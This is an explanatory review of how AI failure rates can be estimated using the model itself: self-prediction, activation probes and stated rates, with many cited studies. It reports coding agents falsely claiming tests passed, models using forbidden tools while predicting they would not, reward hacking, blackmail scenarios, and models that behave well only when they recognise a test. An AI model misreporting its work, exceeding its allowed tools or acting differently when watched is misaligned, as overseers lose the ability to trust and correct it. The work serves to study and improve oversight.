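# Using a model to estimate its own behaviour, and the risk of correlated errors

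## What is being estimated, and why use the model itself?

Anyone who builds or deploys an AI model has reason to ask how often it fails. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text or computer code, may give a wrong answer, help with something it ought to refuse, or misdescribe its own work, whether once in ten requests or once in ten million. The usual method is to run the model on test cases and count the failures. But each case may take a long time to run or judge, and counting gives almost no information when failures are very rare. Researchers have therefore tried to get the estimate from the model itself, by asking what it would do, looking for signs of failure in its internal computations, or having it write down its own failure rate.

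The *studied model* is the model whose behaviour is in question. An *estimator* is any procedure that outputs a guess at how often that model fails, or at the chance that it fails on one input. A *self-estimate* is an estimate made with the studied model. Self-estimates take little effort to produce and draw on information that is unavailable from outside the model, but they rely on the system whose reliability is in doubt.

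For example, a developer gives a coding assistant a task, and the assistant edits files, runs the project's tests (small programs that check whether the code behaves as intended) and writes a report. Sometimes the report states that the tests passed when they did not. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real sessions with the records of the work and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the records. Misreported checks are a small part of the problem. In a separate collection of 339 claims, drawn from cases where a user objected and the agent conceded, only 21 misstated the outcome of a check. But recent models still misreport checks. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished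 program produced the required output on both development cases, although the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

### The target

"How often" has no meaning until someone fixes a model M, an input distribution D and a yes-or-no test C. D gives each possible input a probability; it might be the mix of tasks that developers submit in a month. C returns 1 if the output is a failure and 0 if it is not. The *failure rate* is then

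p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from D.

Wu and Hilton (2024) set the problem in this form in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) keeps the same target. For the coding assistant, x is a task and its project, M(x) is the work and the final report, and C(M(x)) = 1 when the report states that the tests passed but the log shows they did not.

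Wu and Hilton's models always chose the most probable next word fragment, so M was deterministic and each input either always produced the failure or never did. Assistants in ordinary use pick their words partly at random, so the same task can end in an accurate report on one run and a false one on the next. Each input x then has its own probability of failure, r(x), and p is the average of r(x) over D.

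The two quantities can differ greatly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when the researchers generated one answer to each without randomness. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once for 74.0% of the requests. The wording of a request also mattered. For one request, about making a person feel inferior, they estimated the model's chance of a harmful answer at 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, but for the worst of 25 innocent paraphrases it was 1.4 × 10⁻³, ten thousand times higher. r(x) for one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to p.

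The value of p does not determine r(x) either. Suppose one assistant misreports its test results on a random 1% of runs, whatever the task. Another always misreports them when the test program times out, which happens in 1% of tasks, and never otherwise. Both have a failure rate of 1%, but asking which tasks to check is useful only for the second.

C is easy to write down but often hard to carry out. A *ground-truth label* is a judgement, made independently of the studied model, of whether an output was a failure. For a claim about tests, the log supplies most of the evidence a judge needs, but vaguer failures require more. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the research group Wu and Hilton belonged to, gives the example of defining "writes buggy code" by asking GPT-4 whether the output contains bugs and checking whether the answer ends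 in yes. That makes C precise, but C then inherits GPT-4's mistakes.

Such mistakes can be large. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in the reports, it caught 59.71% of those that human annotators had marked. With a checklist of known error patterns, it caught 86.98%. Counting all the flagged claims, including false alarms, would have underestimated the share of unfaithful claims by about a quarter with the plain question and by about 4% with the checklist. This kind of error affects p whichever estimator one uses.

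### What counting leaves out

Plain sampling draws n inputs from D, runs the model on each, applies C and divides the number of failures by n. It is hard to improve on for common failures, and the 37% above came from a count of this kind. But when p is well below 1/n, as Wu and Hilton point out, the count is almost always zero, so it can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

A count of zero still gives an upper bound on the true rate. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive it for small clinical trials in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*. If the true rate is p, then n independent cases all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability drops to 0.05, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For n = 10,000, the limit is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. So an assistant that handles a million tasks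 a day could complete 10,000 test tasks without a false report and still file 300 false reports a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean runs, each of which must be labelled. The cases must also be independent, and ten thousand tasks from forty projects that share a test program provide less evidence than ten thousand independent tasks.

The bound holds only for D. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs on which a model was tested and the inputs it receives later. If the test tasks all came from projects whose tests finish in seconds, the clean runs put no limit on the rate of false reports in projects whose tests take an hour and often time out. Users can cause a shift deliberately by searching for inputs that get around a model's safety training. ARC adds the case of a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves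 well only there, so the move from testing to use triggers the failure. One answer is to widen D until it gives at least a little probability to anything the model might receive. However, the failure rate under such a wide distribution may be tiny, and ARC warns in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* that even billions of samples might then contain no failures.

*Importance sampling* makes each run more informative by drawing more often from cases that seem likely to fail and then reweighting the results. If cases are sampled from a distribution Q instead of D, each case x has weight D(x)/Q(x). The total weight of the failures, divided by the number of cases sampled, is an unbiased estimate of p as long as Q gives some probability to every case that can fail. Suppose timeouts occur in 1 task in 1,000, and an evaluator builds a set of 1,000 test tasks in which half are timeouts. Each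 timeout then has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 150 of the 500 timeouts end in a false report and no other task does, the estimate is 150 × 0.002/1,000, again 3 in 10,000. A plain sample of the same size would most likely have contained no failures.

Angell and colleagues apply this to the model's outputs instead of its inputs. They alter the model's internal state so that harmful answers become more common, then sample from the altered model and reweight the samples. Their estimates match those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but the method depends on a good guess about where the failures are. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of producing a model's rare outputs on demand, on 21 tasks with behaviours as rare as 1 in 100,000. No method both used little compute and was faithful to how the original model produces the behaviour, and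 the closest still had to run that model many times to find examples.

Another option is to extrapolate from test results. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the highest per-query chances of failure seen in testing to forecast how the maximum will rise as the number of queries grows by up to three orders of magnitude. This accounts for the larger number of queries, but not for kinds of input that the test never included.

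### Three ways to use the model

*Self-prediction* means asking the studied model what it would do on an input without letting it carry out the task. An evaluator shows the coding assistant a task and asks whether it would still report that the tests had passed if they failed. The share of yes answers over tasks from D is an estimate of p.

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes as input the model's *activations*, the numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes a text. It is often just a weighted sum of those numbers, and a researcher trains it on past runs with known labels. For the assistant, the probe's score would measure how closely the activations when it writes "all tests pass" resemble those that accompanied past false reports.

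A *model-written failure rate* is a model's stated estimate of how often it fails, or of its chance of failing on a particular task. Whether to take these numbers at face value depends on the model's *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the assistant is well calibrated, about one in ten of the tasks for which it writes "10%" will end in a false report.

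The simplest argument for all three is that they take little time and computation. A self-prediction takes a short question and a short answer, whereas the task itself might need an hour of edits and test runs, and then someone to check the result. A probe adds a little arithmetic to a computation the model already performs. An evaluator can therefore cover a million inputs instead of ten thousand, which reduces sampling error but not systematic error.

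The model may also hold information that its output leaves out. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, gave five models pairs of functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. When asked for a written verdict, the models gave the same one for both functions in 72–97% of pairs. A probe on the models' activations scored the flawed function above its repair in 61–67% of 147 pairs, a modest improvement on the 50% expected by chance. When the models first reasoned step by step, and Wiryadi used the probability they gave to "yes" instead of the written verdict, the probe's lead was statistically significant for only one of the five models. This is evidence that activations can carry more information than the written answer, but it is only indirect evidence about self-estimates because the models had not written the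 code.

Finally, a self-estimate need not wait for a failure. The assistant can predict trouble on a type of project where nobody has yet seen a false report. Probes have this advantage only in part, since whoever trains one needs some failures to train it on. (A *mechanistic estimator*, which computes an estimate from the network's weights without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, aims at the same benefit without putting any question to the model.)

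### A good ranking can give a bad rate

A self-estimate may put inputs in the right order of risk and still get p wrong. Halving every score leaves the order untouched and halves the average. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, includes a probe for falsified statements with an AUROC of 0.979, which means that it gives a falsifying run a higher score than an honest one about 98 times in 100. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns raise a false alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs; at 1% it caught 18.9%. (It used one model's activations on another model's transcripts, and so was not a self-estimate, but the arithmetic is the same.)

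Suppose the 2% holds for whole runs. If 1 run in 100 is falsified, the probe flags about 2.5% of runs, two and a half times the true rate. If 20 in 100 are falsified, it flags about 13%, well below the true rate. The ranking may be enough to decide which runs a person should read first. Turning it into a rate requires an *audit*, which means getting ground-truth labels for a random sample of outputs.

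### Being wrong together and misleading together

The estimator and the model may be wrong on the same inputs. In one of the sessions that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent ran a code checker, kept only the summary line of its output, and announced "All clean." The summary gave the number of files checked and stated that the tool had applied no fixes. This showed that the check had run but not that it had found no errors, and a later check did find one. The same model could be asked beforehand whether it would wrongly report a clean check in such a case. If it takes that summary as proof while working, it will probably do the same while predicting, and answer no. Inputs on which the studied model fails and the estimator wrongly expects success form a *shared blind spot*. Some errors may fall on the same inputs by chance. *Correlated errors* do so more often than they would if the estimator's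 and the model's errors were independent, and how far they distort an estimate depends on how strong the correlation is.

*Coordinated misreporting* is a different worry, because the false estimate serves an aim. Suppose training has left the assistant with a tendency to get its work accepted by any means, so it files false test reports. If asked how often it does this, it has the same reason to give a low figure. A probe doesn't rely on the model's answers, but it does depend on activations that the model's weights produce. A researcher at ARC, writing in a personal capacity, argues that training has optimised those weights to look good to people, "and quite possibly to fool us". He wants to break a model down into pieces that cannot conspire with one another.

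The two worries call for different tests. A wider range of labelled cases should eventually reveal a common misunderstanding. But an assistant that can recognise a test could give accurate reports and self-predictions on every labelled case, then inaccurate ones once the labelling stops.

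## How well can a model predict what it would do?

Even a model with no tendency to mislead can predict its own behaviour wrongly, because it may lack accurate information about what it would do. Most research on this uses harmless questions, where a wrong prediction would not benefit the model, and even there the results conflict.

### The basic test

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of self-prediction that several later studies build on. The researcher first gives the model an ordinary prompt and records its answer. One prompt in the paper asks for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji", and a model might answer "Togo". In a new conversation, where the model cannot see that answer, the researcher quotes the prompt and asks what the second character of its response would be. The prediction is right if the model answers "o".

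For other questions, the model predicts whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two business decisions. The questions are about a property of the answer because a model asked for its whole answer could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and just respond to the prompt. The model must also predict without reasoning in writing, since it could otherwise write out its answer and check whether it has the property.

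A model's accuracy at predicting its own behaviour means little without a baseline. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, someone who always guesses "even" will be right 80% of the time. Binder and colleagues therefore count a model as failing if it does no better than always guessing its most common answer. By that standard, models as released by their developers mostly failed. GPT-4o predicted 32.6% of the properties correctly, Llama 70B 26.4% and GPT-3.5 16.3%. Only GPT-4o beat the baseline, and only slightly.

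The researchers then fine-tuned the models, training them further on 30,000 examples that each paired a hypothetical question with the property of the answer the model had actually given. On six datasets excluded from training, accuracy rose to 49.4% for GPT-4o, 48.5% for Llama 70B and 37.3% for GPT-3.5.

### Does the model know more than an outsider?

Such an improvement does not show that the model has any inside knowledge, because another model could also learn its behaviour from the examples. A model has *privileged access* if it predicts itself better than another model can when given the same outside evidence. To test for this, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model, M1, to predict its own answers, and a second model, M2, on the same number of facts about M1. Both then predicted M1's answers on the unseen datasets.

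Llama 70B and GPT-4o were each better at predicting their own behaviour than the other model was at predicting it. Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted it with 36.6%. Because the advantage held both ways, a difference in general ability can't explain it. A lack of training examples can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. For GPT-3.5, however, the advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

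The trained models' predictions also reflected how likely each answer was, even though the examples gave only M1's most likely answer to each prompt, without its probability. When the researchers sampled 20 answers to each prompt in a task about naming animals, Llama's predictions roughly matched how often each answer appeared. Its miscalibration score, where 0 is perfect, fell from 23.0 before training to 8.7 after, while a different model trained on the same facts about Llama reached only 21.3. Estimating r(x), the chance of failure on a single input, would require a similar ability to predict frequencies.

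Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions, and then tested its predictions on unseen prompts where its own answers had changed as a result. The predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time. If GPT-4o had only memorised a description of itself, its predictions should have matched the old answers. Predictions matched the new answers 76.0% of the time on questions about the model's ethical stance, but only 24.9% of the time on questions about the third character of its response.

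These accuracies are modest, and the properties are very simple. The models also did badly on anything that seemed to require a longer answer, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They could not predict whether their answers would lean towards an opinion. Training on self-prediction did not consistently improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge, or on tasks in which copies of a model had to coordinate.

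### Tests on models without special training

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that privileged access to M1 is not the only difference between M1 and M2. For example, different developers trained Llama and GPT-4o on different data. A model probably predicts similar models better than dissimilar ones, and it is most similar to itself. M1 could therefore predict its own behaviour better than M2 does without any privileged access.

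To separate the two explanations, the researchers tested 21 open models, with no fine-tuning, on pairs of sentences of which only one was grammatical. Because the models were open, the researchers could read the probability each one assigned to each sentence and see which it was more likely to write. They also asked each model which was the better English sentence, then checked whether its answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of other models. Some of the other models were nearly identical to it, having gone through the same training from different random starting points.

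A model's answers matched the probabilities of a very similar model about as well as its own. After accounting for similarity between models, Song and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction, either in this experiment or in a second one on word prediction. The models' answers agreed only weakly with their own probabilities, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, although both usually favoured the grammatical sentence. A model's statement about a sentence and its tendency to produce that sentence seem to draw on partly different knowledge.

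*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion, also without fine-tuning. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, contains 796 items in four tasks. In the first two, a model predicts a particular word of its own reply, or which side of an ethical dilemma it will favour after reasoning step by step. In the third, it works out which prompt produced a given reply. In the fourth, it uses a list of clues to identify the secret word that a copy of itself was describing. Across the benchmark, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Scores on word prediction ranged from 38.2% to 60.4%. The clue task adds little evidence, because every model scored above 90%.

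The ethical dilemmas come closest to predicting a long piece of work from a short question. GPT-5.2's forecast of its reasoned verdict was much closer to that verdict than its immediate answer was. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model already has access to the outcome of its later reasoning. A simpler explanation is that a prompt about careful reasoning leads to a more considered answer. Their analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, fits this simpler explanation, since asking for a forecast spread the model's attention over more of the dilemma. They also compared each model with the average of other models without adjusting for similarity, so Song and colleagues' objection applies to their main result as well.

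### Explanations that help others predict

A model may also reveal what it would do without predicting it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make a decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain it. A second model then predicted what the first would decide about a similar patient who differed in one or two features. It did this with and without the explanation. If the explanation names what the decision depended on, it should make these predictions more accurate.

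If a₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and a₁ its accuracy with it, their measure is

(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. An observer who goes from 70% to 79% has gained 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, or 30%. Over 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. In plain accuracy, this was an increase of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

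Most of the gain remained when a different model wrote the explanation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had made the same decision. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Self-explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which the researchers count as evidence of privileged access. Some of the difference may come from reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which the other model doesn't see. The Gemma models write no such reasoning and showed the smallest difference.

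Some explanations made prediction worse. For the ten models with reported figures, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved, although anyone relying on that principle would have predicted that it would stay on course. The models had no obvious incentive to hide their reasons on these questions, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the result would hold when models have such an incentive.

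### Why the studies disagree

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. Some of the conflict comes from the choice of comparison model. Binder and colleagues compared M1 with models that differed from it in many ways, while Song and colleagues used near twins, so both results can be correct. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) takes the two results together to show that models predict themselves better than they predict others because they can use their own learned concepts. On this reading, the ability requires no awareness of their own processing.

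The relevant comparison depends on the purpose. For a developer who wants to know how often an assistant fails, it doesn't matter that a twin could predict the assistant equally well, unless a twin exists. The realistic alternative is a different model that has seen some of the assistant's past behaviour, and Binder and colleagues found that a model has a large advantage over such a model in predicting itself. However, if the advantage comes from similarity, the estimator will also tend to make mistakes similar to those of the model it studies.

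Training also affects the results. Binder and colleagues' models did poorly until they had learned the task, so an untrained model may fail such a test because it mishandles the question. Song and colleagues deliberately left training out. But training doesn't guarantee that a model will predict itself better than another model can. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each learned to judge claims about how one of them would respond if a prompt were different. Training improved the predictions considerably, but a model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the model itself. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), however, cites work in which models needed fewer examples to learn to explain themselves than to explain another model. Privileged access might therefore help most when examples are scarce. That would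 not explain Binder and colleagues' result, where the model predicting another's behaviour stopped improving while it was still well behind.

The tasks differ as well. A model can have an advantage in predicting itself only where it behaves differently from other models. Naphade and colleagues left plenty of room for such an advantage by choosing prompts that drew varied replies and dilemmas on which three judge models disagreed. Song and colleagues tested judgments of which sentences are grammatical, where models differ much less. They dropped the sentence pairs on which nearly all models agreed, but grammar is still a subject on which good models converge.

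### Self-simulation and its limits

Binder and colleagues suggest that their trained models predict themselves by *self-simulation*, in which a model partly computes the answer it would give, then works out the property it was asked about. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might compute "Fuji" in its earlier layers and "u" in later ones, without writing "Fuji". This would explain why GPT-4o's predictions followed its changed behaviour, since it would be simulating with its changed weights. It would also explain why the predictions reflected the frequencies of less likely answers. The researchers present this explanation as speculation, and their experiments did not examine the models' internals.

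One commenter on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a summary of the work by Binder, Chua and colleagues, argued that fine-tuning had only taught the models to ignore the hypothetical. They would then read the question as "what is the second letter of the next country in this list?", and M1 would predict itself best because it is the model most likely to give M1's answer. The researchers replied that they had not claimed any sophisticated self-awareness, and that an answer reached in this way can still contain information about the model, such as whether it favours wealth-seeking options. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts self-simulation as privileged access, because nobody can recover the simulated response from the prompt alone, but points out that a model can simulate itself without monitoring its own processes.

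For estimating a failure rate, it hardly matters whether a model's simulation of itself counts as introspection; how much of the task it can simulate matters more. A prediction made by internally running the first step of a task is useful if it is correct, but a simulation that repeats the model's mistakes will also hide them.

Predicting a second letter requires working out one word, which the model can do in a single pass through its layers. The name of a story's main character may depend on hundreds of earlier words, each chosen partly at random and each affecting the next. The model normally generates those words and reads them back as it goes, but it can't do this if it has to predict the name immediately.

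Work with tools is even harder to predict. Suppose the coding assistant needs 50 steps to finish a task and would predict each step correctly 98% of the time, given the steps before it. If the errors are independent and any one of them makes the prediction wrong, it will predict the whole sequence correctly only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). It might still predict the final report, because many sequences lead to the same one. But whether the assistant falsely reports that the tests passed may depend on whether they time out, and a model that has not run the tests has to guess whether they will. It could simulate the task at length in writing, but this would lose most of the time saved, and it would still have to invent the test results.

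A failure is also harder to predict than a letter, because the model has to judge its answer as well as predict it. The same difficulty affects the probabilities of success that models state.

### Predicting conduct in safety evaluations

A model should be fairly good at predicting its own refusals through self-simulation, since the first few words of a reply often reveal a refusal. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) adapts the basic test to refusals by asking the model to predict whether it will refuse a request, then giving it the same request in a fresh conversation. If these predictions are accurate, a system could send a person the requests that the model is unsure about.

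Most safety evaluations, however, measure how often a model does something across many situations. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can predict those rates. Its nine evaluations included tests of lying under pressure, reward hacking (getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task) and harmful behaviour by agents. The twelve test subjects included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

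Blandfort and Pawar divided each evaluation into conditions and measured how often the model showed the tested behaviour in each. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition was an academic subject, and the rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. The model then predicted its own rate for each condition. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the predictions don't help tell high-rate conditions from low-rate ones.

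When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.04. The correlation was 0.19 when they saw their own measured rates on other conditions, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But when the researchers showed them the same questions and asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, the answers predicted the models' behaviour about as well, at 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated even more strongly with the studied model's behaviour, at 0.35. The models seem to have been describing AI assistants in general, even when asked about themselves.

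The average of the other models' *measured* rates reached 0.53. Getting that average requires running those models through the same conditions, so it can't replace self-prediction in situations that nobody can stage. It does show that much of the variation between conditions comes from the situation rather than the particular model. On a test of factual knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the model, so self-knowledge could add very little. On one test of whether agents follow a company's policies, the share was about 97%, but the models still predicted themselves poorly.

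Estimating a failure rate requires self-predictions that are close to the measured rates as well as in the right order. When models had only a description of the test, their predictions were on average 19 percentage points too low. The gap was 42 points on PropensityBench, which puts agents under increasing pressure to use forbidden tools. Every model predicted that it would not use them. A more explicit question could make the predictions less accurate. One Gemini model predicted an average reward-hacking rate of 75% when the description was vague, and 0% when the instructions explained that reward hacking meant picking the wrong answer for points. Blandfort and Pawar could not fully separate the models' ignorance of their own behaviour from deliberate misreporting.

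Asking about AI agents in general removed much of this bias. When the model could see the exact questions, its estimates were on average 2 points too low, instead of 9. But large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over nine evaluations. The same method overestimated lying under pressure by 28 points and underestimated forbidden tool use by 19. An evaluator who needs p for one particular behaviour therefore cannot rely on the small average error.

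Newer and larger models were not clearly better at predicting themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of smaller models, with a margin of error wide enough to allow for a small real improvement.

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder and colleagues' training on four open models. It worked as before on single prompts, where Llama-3.3-70B went from 45.8% to 73.6%. But the correlation between the same model's self-reports and its measured rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They hypothesise that a property of the next reply already exists in the model's activations, so training only has to teach the model to report it, whereas a rate across many situations does not exist in any single pass through the network, so a model could at best memorise it. This fits the limits of self-simulation well. Fine-tuning on a model's own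 rates also changed the behaviour that the model was learning to predict, so its reports partly described how it behaved before training.

The results for agents are harder to interpret than the rest. The models saw only the opening of each agentic task, so a poor prediction may reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long interaction more than a lack of self-knowledge. Several of the newest models almost never misbehaved in these tests, which left little to predict, and Blandfort and Pawar could not rule out that they had recognised the tests. In one evaluation, of agents that blackmail people or leak information, running the studied model on similar scenarios invented by another model worked much better than asking it to predict its behaviour. The resulting rates correlated with its measured behaviour at 0.56, compared with 0.18 for its predictions from the test materials. Over all nine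 evaluations, though, the correlation for invented scenarios was only 0.14.

Self-reports may be more useful for detecting a large change in one model. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning on trivia or code. These models described themselves as more harmful without seeing any examples of their behaviour, and their descriptions shifted back after further training made them safer. The effect was strong for the trivia models and weaker and less consistent for the code models. This is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar, since a model's self-description can reflect a large change for the worse without accurately predicting how often it will misbehave in a given situation. A developer could ask a model the same questions after each round of fine-tuning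 and run proper tests if it began to describe itself as more harmful. An unchanged answer would be weaker evidence that its behaviour had stayed the same, because models so readily estimate their own rate of misbehaviour as zero.

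## What can a probe on the model's activations tell us about its failures?

When a developer asks a model about its own behaviour, the result depends on how well the model can describe itself. A probe avoids this by reading the activations instead.

According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes as a first check for *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The probes cost a small fraction of what a classifier built from a second language model would. A first check only has to pick out suspicious requests. To measure a failure rate, the developer also needs to know how many failures the probe misses and how many harmless runs it flags.

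### How to build a probe

Suppose a developer wants to know how often the coding assistant will file a false test report. The developer runs it on 2,000 tasks and gets a ground-truth label for each, with y = 1 for a false report and y = 0 otherwise. For each run, the developer also stores a list of activations, h, from one layer of the network at one *token*, the word fragment a language model processes as a unit. If the token is the last one in the task, before the assistant has written anything, the developer can use h to forecast whether the report will be false. Activations from the moment the assistant writes "all tests pass" come too late to avoid any of the work, but by then the network has processed the test log.

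The developer then fits a logistic regression, which gives each run a score between 0 and 1:

s = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses this formula to test whether a model's activations encode which option in a multiple-choice question is correct. The list w has one weight for each activation, and b moves all the scores up or down. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise

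−Σ [y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)] + λ‖w‖².

The sum is large when the probe gives confident but wrong scores, and the last term keeps the probe's weights small. Training the probe does not change the network.

Finally, the developer chooses a threshold using runs held out from the fitting, and the probe flags every run that scores above it. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of failures that the probe flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of successes that it flags. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms.

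A probe must be tested on held-out runs because activations have so many dimensions. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) probed a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 444 programming problems, with 2,560 activations for each. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate successes from failures perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a perfect score on the training data would mean nothing. Di Cicco compressed the activations, penalised large weights and averaged the results over 50 random splits into training and test problems. The choice of layer can also bias the result. A researcher who tries eight layers and reports the best test score has used the test data for fitting, so Di Cicco chose the layer from the training data in each split.

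### Predicting behaviour before the first word

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (NeurIPS, 2025), Ashok and May tested how much of a model's behaviour a probe can predict before the model produces any output. They took activations at the last token of the prompt, from layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, and used probes to predict what the model would do after writing out its reasoning, such as which answer it would choose or whether it would decline to answer.

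The probes made a prediction only when they were confident, and otherwise the model ran as usual. Ashok and May set the confidence threshold so that about 90% of the predictions should be right. The share of inputs on which the probes were confident varied widely:

| Behaviour | Inputs with a prediction | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a malicious request | 83% | over 90% |
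| Declining an unanswerable question | 15% and 44% on two datasets | over 90% |
| Breaking a required JSON format | over 8% on two datasets, none on a third | as low as 84% |
| Giving a low-confidence answer | about 4% | high |

Refusals were the easiest to predict, perhaps because the request alone often determines whether a model will refuse. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports in the abstract of its conference version that a warning system built on the probes reduced jailbreaking by 91%.

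Ashok and May also used the probes to save computation on 27 text-classification datasets. When a probe was confident about the model's eventual answer, they took that answer and skipped the reasoning. This cut computation by 65% on average and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points. On average, accuracy rose slightly, because the probes tended to mispredict the model's answer on questions that the model was more likely to get wrong anyway. That is harmless when the goal is to save computation, but it is a bad sign for using probes to estimate failures.

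Ashok and May trained probes to predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, but the probes' accuracy was close to chance. They suggest that a linear probe can find only what the activations already encode well, and that when a model lacks a piece of knowledge, its activations may contain no sign of the gap.

### What the 90% guarantee covers

The "provable bounds on the estimation error" claimed in the abstract are based on a method called *conformal prediction*. In its standard form, the method starts with n validation cases and gives each a score of 1 minus the probability that the probe assigned to the true outcome. For a 90% guarantee, it sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff. For a new input, it lists every outcome whose score is at or below the cutoff. The list has at least a 90%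 chance of containing the true outcome however poor the probe is, but a poor probe produces longer lists.

The guarantee assumes that the validation cases and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from the same D meet this condition, but a distribution shift breaks it. The 90% is also an average over all inputs, so a method could meet it while failing on every task whose tests time out, as long as such tasks are rare.

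In their experiments, Ashok and May instead chose the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of the probe's confident predictions on the validation data were right. The standard guarantee does not apply to this rule, because 90% in a sample is only an estimate of the accuracy on new cases. If 100 validation cases pass the threshold and 90 of the predictions are right, the true accuracy could easily be 84%, the lowest figure in the JSON test.

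Even a valid bound of this kind would be of little use for rare failures. If the assistant files a false report on 1% of tasks, a probe that always predicts an accurate report will be right 99% of the time, so it will meet a 90% accuracy target while missing every failure.

### Predicting whether an answer will be correct

Other researchers have had more success than Ashok and May in predicting errors. Di Cicco used a probe on Qwen3-4B's activations at the end of each programming problem, before the model had written any code, to predict whether the code would pass its tests. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881, where chance is 0.5. Some of its performance came from the length of the problem, which alone gave 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every activation, the probe still reached 0.842.

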